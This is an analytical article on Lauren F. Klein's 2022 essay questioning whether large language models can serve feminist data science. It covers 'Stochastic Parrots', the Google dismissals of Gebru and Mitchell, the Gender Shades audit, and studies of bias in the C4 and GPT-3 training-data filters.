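# Lauren F. Klein's essay "Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?" (2022)

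## What led to the essay: Data Feminism, "Stochastic Parrots" and a 2021 roundtable

*Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* is a short essay by Lauren F. Klein, who teaches English and quantitative methods at Emory University and works in the digital humanities, the study of literature, history and culture with computers. Klein asks whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are too big and too compromised for humanities scholars to work with. The essay makes three assertions about unequal power, technology's role in it, and refusal, but gives no final answer. It appeared in *Startwords*, a periodical of the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, which announced the issue on 1 August 2022 in *Announcing Issue 3 of Startwords*. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, so Klein was writing before LLMs were widely used.

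### What a large language model is

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper Klein was responding to, defines a language model as a system trained to estimate how likely a piece of text is, given the words before it or on either side. It is trained on a large collection of text, called the training corpus. For each gap in a passage, the model computes a probability for every word that might fill it. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the actual word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that word more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the model can continue or complete a sentence fluently.

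Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses a huge general corpus and takes most of the computing power. Fine-tuning continues training briefly on a smaller corpus chosen for a purpose, such as court records or nineteenth-century novels. A scholar with a modest grant can often afford to fine-tune a model but not to pretrain a large one, and much of the dispute that follows is about who can pay for pretraining.

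GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was the standard example of scale when Klein wrote. Bender and colleagues list it at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. Google's slightly older BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, so GPT-3 had about five hundred times as many parameters and about thirty-five times as much text.

### The position Klein started from

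Klein did not come to the question as an opponent of computing. Before graduate school Klein worked in software development, and later used machine learning to study abolitionist newspapers. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio, a former freelance programmer, and Klein start from the fact that some groups hold far more power than others. They ask data scientists to notice where their standard practices reinforce that inequality, and then to use data against it. Seven principles organize the book:

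- examine power;
- challenge power;
- elevate emotion and embodiment, which means counting lived experience as knowledge;
- rethink binaries and hierarchies, including the division of people into two genders;
- embrace pluralism, with priority for local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge;
- consider context, since unequal social relations shape every dataset;
- make labor visible, by crediting everyone whose work went into the data.

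The book's opening case shows why D'Ignazio and Klein thought this could work. Christine Darden, a Black mathematician at NASA's Langley center, could see that men there rose faster than women. Gloria Champine of the center's Equal Opportunity Office had been compiling figures on gender and rank, which confirmed that women with the same credentials and performance reviews as men were promoted at very different rates. Champine showed a bar chart of the figures to Darden's director, who was shocked, and Darden got the promotion. D'Ignazio and Klein do not treat this as a simple success, because they think Darden's word should have been enough. They also don't think every system deserves repair, and they say that PredPol, a program that directed police patrols using historical crime data, should not exist. Still, they call data part of the solution as well as part of the problem, a position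 Klein later called "guarded optimism".

Their standard for a good project is co-liberation. Behind it lies the belief that oppressive systems harm everyone, including those on top, so that people from dominant and minoritized groups have to free themselves together. ("Minoritized" describes a group that a more powerful one devalues, whatever its numbers.) D'Ignazio and Klein set this against "data for good", a common label for charitable data projects. A table in the book, which Klein reproduces in the essay, gives seven features of data for co-liberation:

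1. Members of minoritized groups, working in community, lead the project.
2. Members of minoritized groups manage the money and resources.
3. The community owns and governs the data.
4. The community takes part in the analysis and checks the numbers against what it knows.
5. Data scientists act as facilitators and guides, not as "rock stars and wizards".
6. The design of the project includes data education and the transfer of knowledge.
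7. The design also includes building solidarity and shared understanding in the community.

The seven criteria concern who decides, who pays and who owns, not how accurate an analysis is. It is fairly easy to picture a neighborhood group meeting them with a survey or a map, but harder to picture one doing so with a 570-gigabyte corpus.

### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "Stochastic Parrots" in March 2021. They asked researchers to weigh costs before building language models and to put effort into methods that do not need ever more data, but they did not call for an end to the models.

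"Stochastic Parrots" relies on estimates of carbon emissions by Emma Strubell and collaborators. Training one translation model, together with an automated search for the best design, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits some 5 tonnes a year. That figure is an extreme case because the search multiplies the computing needed. A single training run of BERT used roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues care at least as much about who is harmed. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody builds comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

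"Stochastic Parrots" argues that making training data larger does not make it more diverse. OpenAI assembled the corpus of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off such sites, and filtering out text that contains forbidden words removes more voices. Movements such as Black Lives Matter also change how people speak, while a model keeps the language of the year in which its developers collected the text. Bender and colleagues propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document within that budget.

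"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that the field was spending its effort badly. Researchers were competing to raise scores on tests meant to measure language understanding, yet models could pass some of these tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. This competition took time away from work on smaller, carefully chosen datasets and on languages for which terabytes of text do not exist.

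The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. Bender and colleagues hold that a model learns only from the form of language, since its training data contain no speaker's intention and no shared situation. They call it a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together forms it has encountered according to how likely they are to combine (stochastic means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people interpret any fluent text as if someone had meant it. This makes text dangerous when nobody is accountable for it. Facebook's translation software once turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. One can accept that fluent output can do harm, as this case shows, without accepting the theory of meaning, which was the paper's claim most open to dispute among humanists.

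### Two dismissals at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Gebru lost her job over the paper before it appeared. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. According to Dean, the authors shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting. Reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted in the review. Google refused, and Dean wrote that the company accepted her resignation.

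In an email to colleagues that Platformer also printed, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than thirty researchers. By her account, after two months a superior called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her, without discussion, to retract the paper within about a week, and she could hear the objections only if her manager read them to her from a confidential document. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) adds that she had asked to negotiate a last working day after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she returned. NDTV reported her saying that Google fired her for refusing either to retract the paper or to remove its Google authors' names.

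In both accounts, Google blocked the paper and Gebru raised the prospect of leaving. The accounts differ on whether that amounted to resigning and whether the review was ordinary. Some outside evidence about the review favors Gebru. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote in a Twitter post quoted by MIT Technology Review that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works. Members of Gebru's team also disputed Dean's judgment of the draft, according to Fortune (2020), and more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

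Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, in a dispute over her conduct. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, quotes Google's statement that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and that Google had then locked her out of its network for five weeks. She had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing. Her account of what she did is compatible with Google's. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether".

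Klein describes Gebru and Mitchell as fired and then harassed online, and for her these events put in doubt how far the data science of *Data Feminism* was possible. She does not explain her reasoning, but the book suggests it. Champine's chart worked because a director inside the institution looked at it and acted. Gebru and Mitchell had also presented evidence to their own institution. In the book, D'Ignazio and Klein had given three examples of what they meant by data science, one of which was Mitchell's research on what people leave unsaid when they describe images.

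### The roundtable and the papers beside Klein's

The essay began as a contribution to an online roundtable on 26 October 2021. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities held it as part of a workshop series on building language tools for neglected languages, including Quechua, Yiddish and Yoruba. DARIAH-EU, a European research network for the humanities, lists as panelists McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Klein, Ted Underwood of the University of Illinois and Gimena del Rio Riande of the University of Buenos Aires. The three humanists, Klein, Underwood and del Rio Riande, wrote position papers, which *Startwords* published in summer 2022.

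In *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, Underwood disputes the theory that meaning is only what one person intends to tell another. Underwood argues that historians have always found meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and ruins too, which had no single author with a plan. A program that recombines patterns from a mass of text may be a poor model of a mind but a good model of a culture, which is what historians study. This also changes how bias looks, because a historian who wants to compare perspectives can train separate models on different newspapers or decades and measure how they diverge. One of Underwood's examples is a study Klein co-wrote on abolitionist newspapers.

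This is persuasive for scholars who choose their own corpora, but less so for the public, who get one model from one company. Underwood concedes that such a model faces "a delicate balancing act". Underwood also worries about power, because training many models takes thousands of processors, which technology firms have and universities mostly lack. The version posted before the event named lighter models as one way around this, and both versions point to open-source groups and public computing as signs that the largest firms might not keep the field to themselves.

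In *On Spanish-Speaking Parrots*, Del Rio Riande compares two Spanish models that appeared in the same month of 2021. MarIA came from the National Library of Spain and the Barcelona supercomputer MareNostrum, which reduced 59 terabytes of archived web pages to 201 million documents. BERTIN was a cheaper attempt by a small volunteer team at an event run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

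The team had about ten days, so it could not use everything. De la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022), in *BERTIN*, took the Spanish part of mC4, a corpus drawn from a public crawl of the web, which holds some 416 million documents, and cut it to about 50 million. To choose them they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, computed with a simple model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia. Very low perplexity tends to mark short, repetitive pages, and very high perplexity may mark poor ones. The most successful of their methods kept a document W with probability

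p(W) = α · exp(−(1/β) · ((pp(W) − m) / m)²)

where pp(W) is the document's perplexity and m the median. Documents near the median had the best chance of selection; α sets how many survive overall, and β how quickly the chance falls away on either side. The team then pretrained for half the usual number of steps. On finding names of people and places in text, their best model scored 87.8 against 87.6 for the MarIA model of similar size, which had learned from four times as many documents. An older Spanish model beat both at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

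That is good evidence that careful selection can replace a great deal of text, though only for small models. The MarIA model in the comparison has 125 million parameters, about 1/1,400 as many as GPT-3. The smaller corpus also didn't eliminate bias. BERTIN completed a sentence about a woman's place with "house" and "bed", and one about a man's place with "street" and "city". It also tended to use the Spanish of Spain, including a verb for catching a bus that is obscene in much of Latin America. De la Rosa told del Rio Riande that the team had considered bias only as an afterthought, and that it is hard to reduce after training.

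In *Parrots*, their introduction to the issue, Toma Tasovac and Natalia Ermolaev present BERTIN as a more ethical alternative to the models that Bender and colleagues criticized. Del Rio Riande calls it a "middle ground" and notes that the project is not at war with companies. It relied on Google for its pretraining, which took place five months after the company dismissed Mitchell and used three units of Google's specialized chips and free Google Cloud credits.

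## The essay's argument: unequal power, refusal and the limits of reform

Klein does not discuss BERTIN, but its reliance on Google is the kind of dependence that worries her. The dismissals at Google had made her doubt how far anyone could remake data science. A year later she asked whether LLMs are the "limit case" for that effort, systems that feminist data scientists cannot turn to just ends, however carefully they work. Even if LLMs cannot be reformed, Klein thinks literary and historical scholars have a good deal to say about them, whether or not they use the models.

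Klein says she has no definitive answer yet, but she offers three assertions that she calls unequivocal: nothing is outside unequal power, all technologies are "imbricated" in it (they overlap with it), and refusal is in itself a generative act. The second assertion follows more or less from the first, but the third follows from neither and needs its own evidence.

### Power, data and who pays

Klein's first example comes from *Data Feminism*. The American retailer Target can use its customer data to predict that someone is pregnant and then sell that person baby products, but there is not enough medical data to predict whether the same person will be at risk of dying in childbirth. This is because a retailer had the money and the motive to collect the first dataset, while nobody with comparable means collected the second. Power therefore affects which questions researchers can ask, as well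 as the answers they get.

Klein extends the point to web corpora, digitized libraries and the archive of slavery. Almost no first-hand accounts by enslaved people exist, because those in power controlled what entered the archive and who was authorized to write. The historian Jessica Marie Johnson calls such gaps "null values", spaces that a scholar holds open for people who certainly lived but whose stories are unknown. Here Klein advises building datasets and models anyway, while staying aware of what they lack, rather than refusing to build them.

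For technology, Klein cites Jeffrey Binder's history of topic modeling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and uses them to sort large numbers of documents by subject. Digital humanists use it on novels and newspapers. Binder traces it to US intelligence agencies' need to scan foreign newswires quickly for signs of conflict. Klein's other example is spaCy, a text analysis package whose language models were trained on OntoNotes, an annotated corpus that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund. These histories show that military money shaped the tools. Klein doesn't claim that a scholar who runs a topic model on old newspapers serves any military purpose today, and the histories wouldn't be enough to support that claim.

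Academics' present dependence on large firms matters more to Klein's argument, and she draws on Meredith Whittaker to explain it. Whittaker, by Klein's account, lost her own job at Google for organizing workers. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, which a few large firms own, and not from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to work on leading systems need data and processors that only these firms have, so they accept the firms' infrastructure and often their funding. This corporate capture gives the firms influence over what the field studies and what the public learns about AI. Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

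Klein adds that decades of cuts to universities have left scholars to raise the money for computing, students and even their own salaries. As a result, many of them, especially at public institutions, can hardly afford to turn a company down.

Whittaker's claim about breakthroughs is disputable, because the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, was new in 2017. But Google researchers devised it, so this exception does little to weaken her account of who controls the field. The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell, at least as the two describe them, also fit what she writes about dissent.

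### Two cases of refusal

Given this dependence, Klein writes, the clearest response may be to refuse to develop new models, improve existing ones, or take part in the work at all. She gives two examples of refusals that had results.

One began with an audit. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing test collections were no use for comparing skin types, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because many of the members are women. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers split the scale into a lighter and a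 darker half. They ran the programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African members alone, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. In this group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

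Klein writes that Buolamwini called for a complete ban on facial recognition software rather than for better training data, because more accurate software would probably increase the policing of Black and brown people. This account leaves out that Buolamwini and Gebru did ask for more representative face datasets in the 2018 paper, along with error rates broken down by group and work to close the gaps. The skewed datasets they examined were test sets, and the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini's position hardened later. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that software able to recognize skin type fairly accurately could be used for racial profiling. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until it had suitable rules in place.

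That is a conditional moratorium on one group of users. The campaigns on the Algorithmic Justice League's *policy/advocacy* page, which Klein cites for the ban, are also mostly about particular uses. Buolamwini's organization asked New York to keep biometric surveillance out of schools and asked Amazon to stop selling its software to police. "Altogether" seems too strong, but the reasoning Klein attributes to Buolamwini is right. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reasons the same way. Robert Williams, a Black man in Michigan, spent 30 hours in jail after a false match, and the ACLU holds that a more accurate system would still leave the larger problem of what police do with it.

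The campaigners got some of what they wanted. San Francisco passed a ban in May 2019, shortly before Buolamwini testified. The University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini* profile credits the audit with compelling three technology companies to halt sales to police. The audit surely helped, but it was hardly the only cause, since IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced those halts in June 2020, in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The same month, four members of Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and to withhold certain grants from states and cities that did not ban police use, as Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) reported.

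Federal agencies still used facial recognition. In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Buolamwini (2024) testified to the US Commission on Civil Rights about its use by the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. In *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*, Bagchi said a coalition of civil rights groups was still asking the commission for bans. By 2025 the League was also reminding air passengers that they may opt out of face scans, a much smaller demand than a ban.

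Klein's other example is ml5.js, a free software library that lets students and artists run machine learning models in a web browser. One of its features was word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A program can then do a kind of arithmetic with meanings. In an illustration from the ml5.js *Word2Vec* documentation, egg plus cat equals kitten. In October 2021 the ml5.js team announced that its example word models contained racial slurs. Klein writes that the team withdrew the model until it could train another, and that this left the entire library nonfunctional. The second claim can't be quite right, because the library's image classifier and body tracker were separate models.

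The ml5.js team never seems to have replaced the word model. ml5.js' *Releases* page mentions no replacement for the old library. ml5.js (2025) describes a version 1.0, released in August 2024, that dropped unmaintained or rarely used features. The models it names handle bodies, hands, faces, images and sounds, but not words. In 2021, the team adopted a code of conduct, with help from a law clinic at New York University, and a license that obliges users to follow it. These steps fit Klein's remark that refusal works best together with a recommitment to values or action.

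People who worked with the same library responded in other ways. In politetype's *Final Project*, a student describes building a poem generator on ml5's list of 5,000 common words and seeing it pick a slur at random. The student concluded that the real faults were using the list without checking it and offering it to beginners without a warning. The word's presence was not itself the problem, since anyone building an anti-racist tool would need data that includes hate speech. The finished project replaces each of four words with a number, so that readers can see something is missing. Ciston's *Critical AI Sentiment Dataset Explorer* also keeps offensive material visible. This tutorial uses an ml5 model that rates how positive a sentence is, and it warns readers before showing them the film reviews the model was trained on. Readers find that a sentence about families with "a gay son" scores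 95.9 out of 100, while one with "a gay daughter" scores 36.8. Withdrawing the model would have spared some people an insult, but it would also have hidden the difference in scores.

Neither of Klein's cases concerned an LLM, and the people in them had leverage that a literary scholar who declines to use GPT-3 usually lacks. The ml5.js team owned the copy it withdrew, so its refusal took effect at once. Buolamwini did not own the products that Microsoft and IBM sold, but she had measurements that embarrassed the companies. The scholar does not control GPT-3 and usually has no such evidence.

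### Co-liberation applied to LLMs

Klein then measures LLMs against the criteria for co-liberation from *Data Feminism*. She takes up six of the seven:

| Criterion | What Klein writes about LLMs | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The computing required may make it impossible for outsiders, let alone minoritized groups, to lead a model's training or development | Cost |
| Money | It is hard to see a corporation letting an outside group manage a budget that reflects a model's true cost, even if it gives grants | Corporate ownership |
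| Data ownership | Can one community, or several together, own and govern enough text to train a model from the ground up? | Size of the corpus |
| Checking by communities | How could members check results unless they help design the tools that explain them? | Opacity |
| Knowledge transfer | Can companies and their staff pass on skills without serving the profit motive? | Corporate ownership |
| Solidarity | Can systems defined by scale ever serve slow, careful, local work, even outside the corporate sphere? | Scale itself |

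Klein gives arguments only for her points about leadership and money, and even there she hedges. She raises the rest mostly as questions, to which she seems to expect the answer no, but she doesn't give the reasoning for that answer.

The right-hand column is not Klein's, and it suggests that one remedy would resolve some of the six difficulties but not others. Suppose a public body paid for training and let community representatives direct it. The objections about money and knowledge transfer would largely disappear, and the objection about leadership would depend on how the body made its decisions. Klein raises this possibility when she asks what other infrastructures, including governmental ones, might free researchers from the technology firms. Data ownership and checking would remain hard, because the corpus would be just as large and the model just as opaque. Only the question about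 solidarity is meant to apply to an LLM regardless of who owns it, and it is the weakest of the six. In *Data Feminism*, building solidarity is a task for the people who design a project, not for tools such as spreadsheets or maps, and it is unclear why an LLM should have to do it.

### One voice at the margins

Another of Klein's objections concerns knowledge more than ownership. Decades of feminist thought, she writes, have confirmed that a single voice at the margins can teach at least as much as a large group at the center. She asks how scholars using LLMs can hold on to this insight and amplify the oppositional ideas in marginal texts instead of merely assimilating them.

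The way developers pretrain a model explains the worry. Kesting, in *Large Language Models*, describes the aim as learning the probability distribution of a dataset. In the usual method, training reduces the average error

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | cᵢ)

where N is the number of words in the corpus, wᵢ is one of those words, cᵢ is its context, and p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually occurs. Every word has the weight 1/N. A memoir of 100,000 words in a corpus of 100 billion therefore contributes one millionth of the total. If its author uses a word against its common meaning, the model reduces its average error far more by learning the common meaning. A historian might reasonably do the reverse, and let that one memoir overturn what the other texts say.

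The effect also appears in a simpler system, a filter for abusive comments. Ben Hutchinson of Google explained that the filter had learned to treat "gay" as a toxic word because most of the online text containing it in the training data was harassment. TechCentral.ie's *Google reclaiming identity labels to improve machine learning abuse filters* quotes his warning that such a filter could block a man who writes that he is young, proud, gay and living with HIV. The man's sentence is better evidence of what the word means to gay people than the insults are, but the insults were more common in the training data.

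A model can still pick up a rare voice. The formula contains the context cᵢ, so the model can learn that certain words follow in one kind of writing and not in another, and a user who supplies a page of the memoir may get a continuation in its style. Fine-tuning on a chosen collection has a much larger effect because it changes the weights. Frequency mostly determines the default answer, which a model gives when nobody has asked for a particular perspective. Klein's claim is also about what a reader can learn from a text, and a scholar who runs a model can still read the memoir. The conflict becomes serious when scholars use the model's output in place of reading the text.

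Klein knows that scholars can fine-tune an LLM, but she doubts that they can tell what effect the fine-tuning has had. Parameters in older models often corresponded to particular words or features of the text, but those in an LLM do not. A historian who fine-tunes one on a chosen collection therefore cannot easily say how much of a result comes from that collection and how much from the far larger corpus the model was first trained on. This seems to be her best reason for calling LLMs compromised as instruments of knowledge, and it does not depend on who owns the models.

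### What the argument can and cannot establish

If unequal power shapes every technology, it cannot explain why LLMs in particular might be unacceptable. Topic modeling came out of intelligence work, and scholars use it without much anguish. LLMs differ from such older tools in their scale and cost, which lead to dependence on a few firms, energy use, and text that nobody can read in full. Klein's central question contains two complaints, that LLMs are too big and that they are too compromised, and a case against LLMs in particular must rest mainly on the first.

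This doesn't defeat the argument, because a difference of degree can still exclude people. Someone who can't pay for pretraining can't lead it, even if money is the only barrier. But that barrier moves when costs fall or someone else pays, so Klein's question is partly about what LLMs are and partly about conditions in 2022.

A scholar who refuses to use LLMs does not escape unequal power either, since firms keep building them and the scholar's university may keep buying them. Refusal is therefore not especially pure and has to be judged by its results, as Klein's word "generative" suggests. By that standard, the campaign against police facial recognition did fairly well, and the withdrawal of the ml5 word model did rather less well.

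Whittaker's account also gives a reason to distinguish between the kinds of refusal that Klein lists together. Whittaker warns that when firms sideline critical researchers, the public loses vital knowledge about what AI costs and whom it harms. Critics would cause the same loss if they refused to study LLMs, but not if they refused to build or improve them. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, had to run the companies' programs in order to criticize them.

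Few published responses seem to engage with this reasoning. In *Parrots*, Tasovac and Ermolaev read Klein as asking whether everyone who works around unequal resources, in industry, academia or private life, should embrace "radical refusal" and try to change the system instead. This reading goes further than Klein did. She was writing about humanities scholars, said only that refusal "may be" the most compelling response, and ended by looking for ways to continue. She pointed to Mitchell's move to Hugging Face and to the research institute that Gebru founded in December 2021, which is meant to let researchers take part while living in their own communities. She also asked humanists to help reimagine LLMs.

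In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, Seth Perlow, who teaches English at Georgetown University, takes a contrary view of how humanists should react to AI, though he is not replying to Klein. He thinks scholars should question their reflex of defending literature against AI, for example by insisting that machine-written poems lack some essential quality, such as style or emotion. Klein's objection is about who owns and governs the models, and it would apply even if the poems were excellent.

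## Whose language the training text contains: the essay's claims and later measurements

Klein's assertion that nothing is outside unequal power includes a claim about text that anyone with a copy of a training corpus can check. She argues that when developers clean up web pages, they remove some people's language more than other people's. Her examples are the blocklist used to filter C4, a corpus that Google researchers built, and the quality filter used on GPT-3's training data. Both examples hold up fairly well, but later measurements suggest that, for African American Language at least, the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

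### The blocklist behind C4

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its builders deleted lines without closing punctuation, along with very short pages and pages not clearly in English. They also removed every page that contained any word on a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

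The rule takes no account of how a page uses a word, as three invented pages show:

| Invented page | Contains a listed word? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post insults a neighbor with a listed slur | Yes | Goes |
| An essay quotes the same slur to explain what hearing it at school did to the writer | Yes | Goes |
| A blog post claims that families from one country are dirty and that no landlord should rent to them | No | Stays |

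Klein, who takes the example from "Stochastic Parrots", writes that C4 therefore lacks all discussions of the listed words, including criticism and attempts to reclaim them. This is slightly overstated, since an essay that spells a slur with asterisks gets through, as does abuse spelled the same way.

Dodge and colleagues, who included Margaret Mitchell, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion words and punctuation marks to 156 billion. It therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word. That would make long documents, such as novels and court judgments, more likely to be missing from the corpus.

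To see what had gone, the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers then took 22 search patterns for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and computed for each the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

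PMI = log [ p(mention, removed) / (p(mention) · p(removed)) ]

This measure is above zero when pages with the mention are removed more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist therefore often removed the kind of page it was meant to remove, but a considerable share of the pages it removed were not of that kind.

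Their best-known figures concern varieties of English. A program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data assigned each page to the variety it most resembled:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

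These figures describe language, not authors, so a Black lawyer's standard English would probably count as White-aligned. The program is also rather poor at identifying African American Language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. The readers found features of the language in 45% of the texts the program had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the lost 42% may have been spam.

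The direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size. Deas and colleagues also used a different program that detects grammatical constructions, such as the missing "is" in "he at home", and every construction was rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist.

### GPT-3's quality filter

GPT-3's developers selected web pages by how closely they resembled text the developers already trusted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the procedure in an appendix. The developers trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier gave every crawled page a score s between 0 and 1. The developers then drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number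 exceeded 1 − s.

They set the distribution's parameter to 9. With the software function they used, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹, so that

P(kept) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page scored 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, a page scored 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and a page scored 0.1 has a 0.3% chance. The random draw lets in a few unusual pages, as the developers intended, but the rule is still strict.

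OpenAI did not release the classifier, so the study Klein relies on used a replica. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit the purpose because the genre stays roughly the same while the neighborhoods differ. For 968 of the schools, the researchers related the average score to facts about the school and its area. With the other factors held constant, each of these changes went with a rise of about one percentage point:

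- a county population 14 percentage points more urban;
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree;
- a doubling of local home values;
- a school four times as large.

These effects are modest, and the factors in the regression explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which is hard to explain by wealth alone. But the survival rule magnifies small differences in score. Other things equal, wholly urban and wholly rural counties differed by about 0.07 on average. Lowering a page's score by that much, from 0.50 to 0.43, cuts its chance of survival from 2.6% to 1.7%, or by about a third. If the replica resembles the original, a modest bias in scores produced a larger bias in the corpus.

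Klein also mentions preferences of theme and style, and here the effects are much bigger. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The scores didn't track reliability, since articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy news sites scored about the same. When Gururangan and colleagues scored Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels, which a literary scholar may find at least as troubling as the figures on home values.

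### Tests of other filters

Klein and her co-authors later collected wider evidence for *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study that used the pages on which website owners describe themselves. They gathered 10.3 million of these pages, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries, and took another page at random from each site. They then ran ten filters on those other pages, six meant to measure quality and four to recognize English.

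Topic had the largest effect on which pages the quality filters kept. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a replica of GPT-3's filter retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. When they discarded only the lowest-scoring tenth, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. Realtors are not a marginalized group, so this result suggests that such a filter mainly selects pages on subjects that its model texts cover well.

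Social standing also had some effect, with pages by people in less prestigious occupations receiving slightly lower quality scores. But Lucy and colleagues found no significant link with a country's wealth, and nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals', the opposite of what they had expected. Klein's essay does not mention exclusion by language filters. One program for recognizing English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because some of those pages mix English with other languages.

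The study did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied both using mentions of well-known people. They took five samples of about 103,000 web documents and searched Wikidata, a public database, for everyone named in them. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people of postcolonial origin, a category that includes African Americans, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

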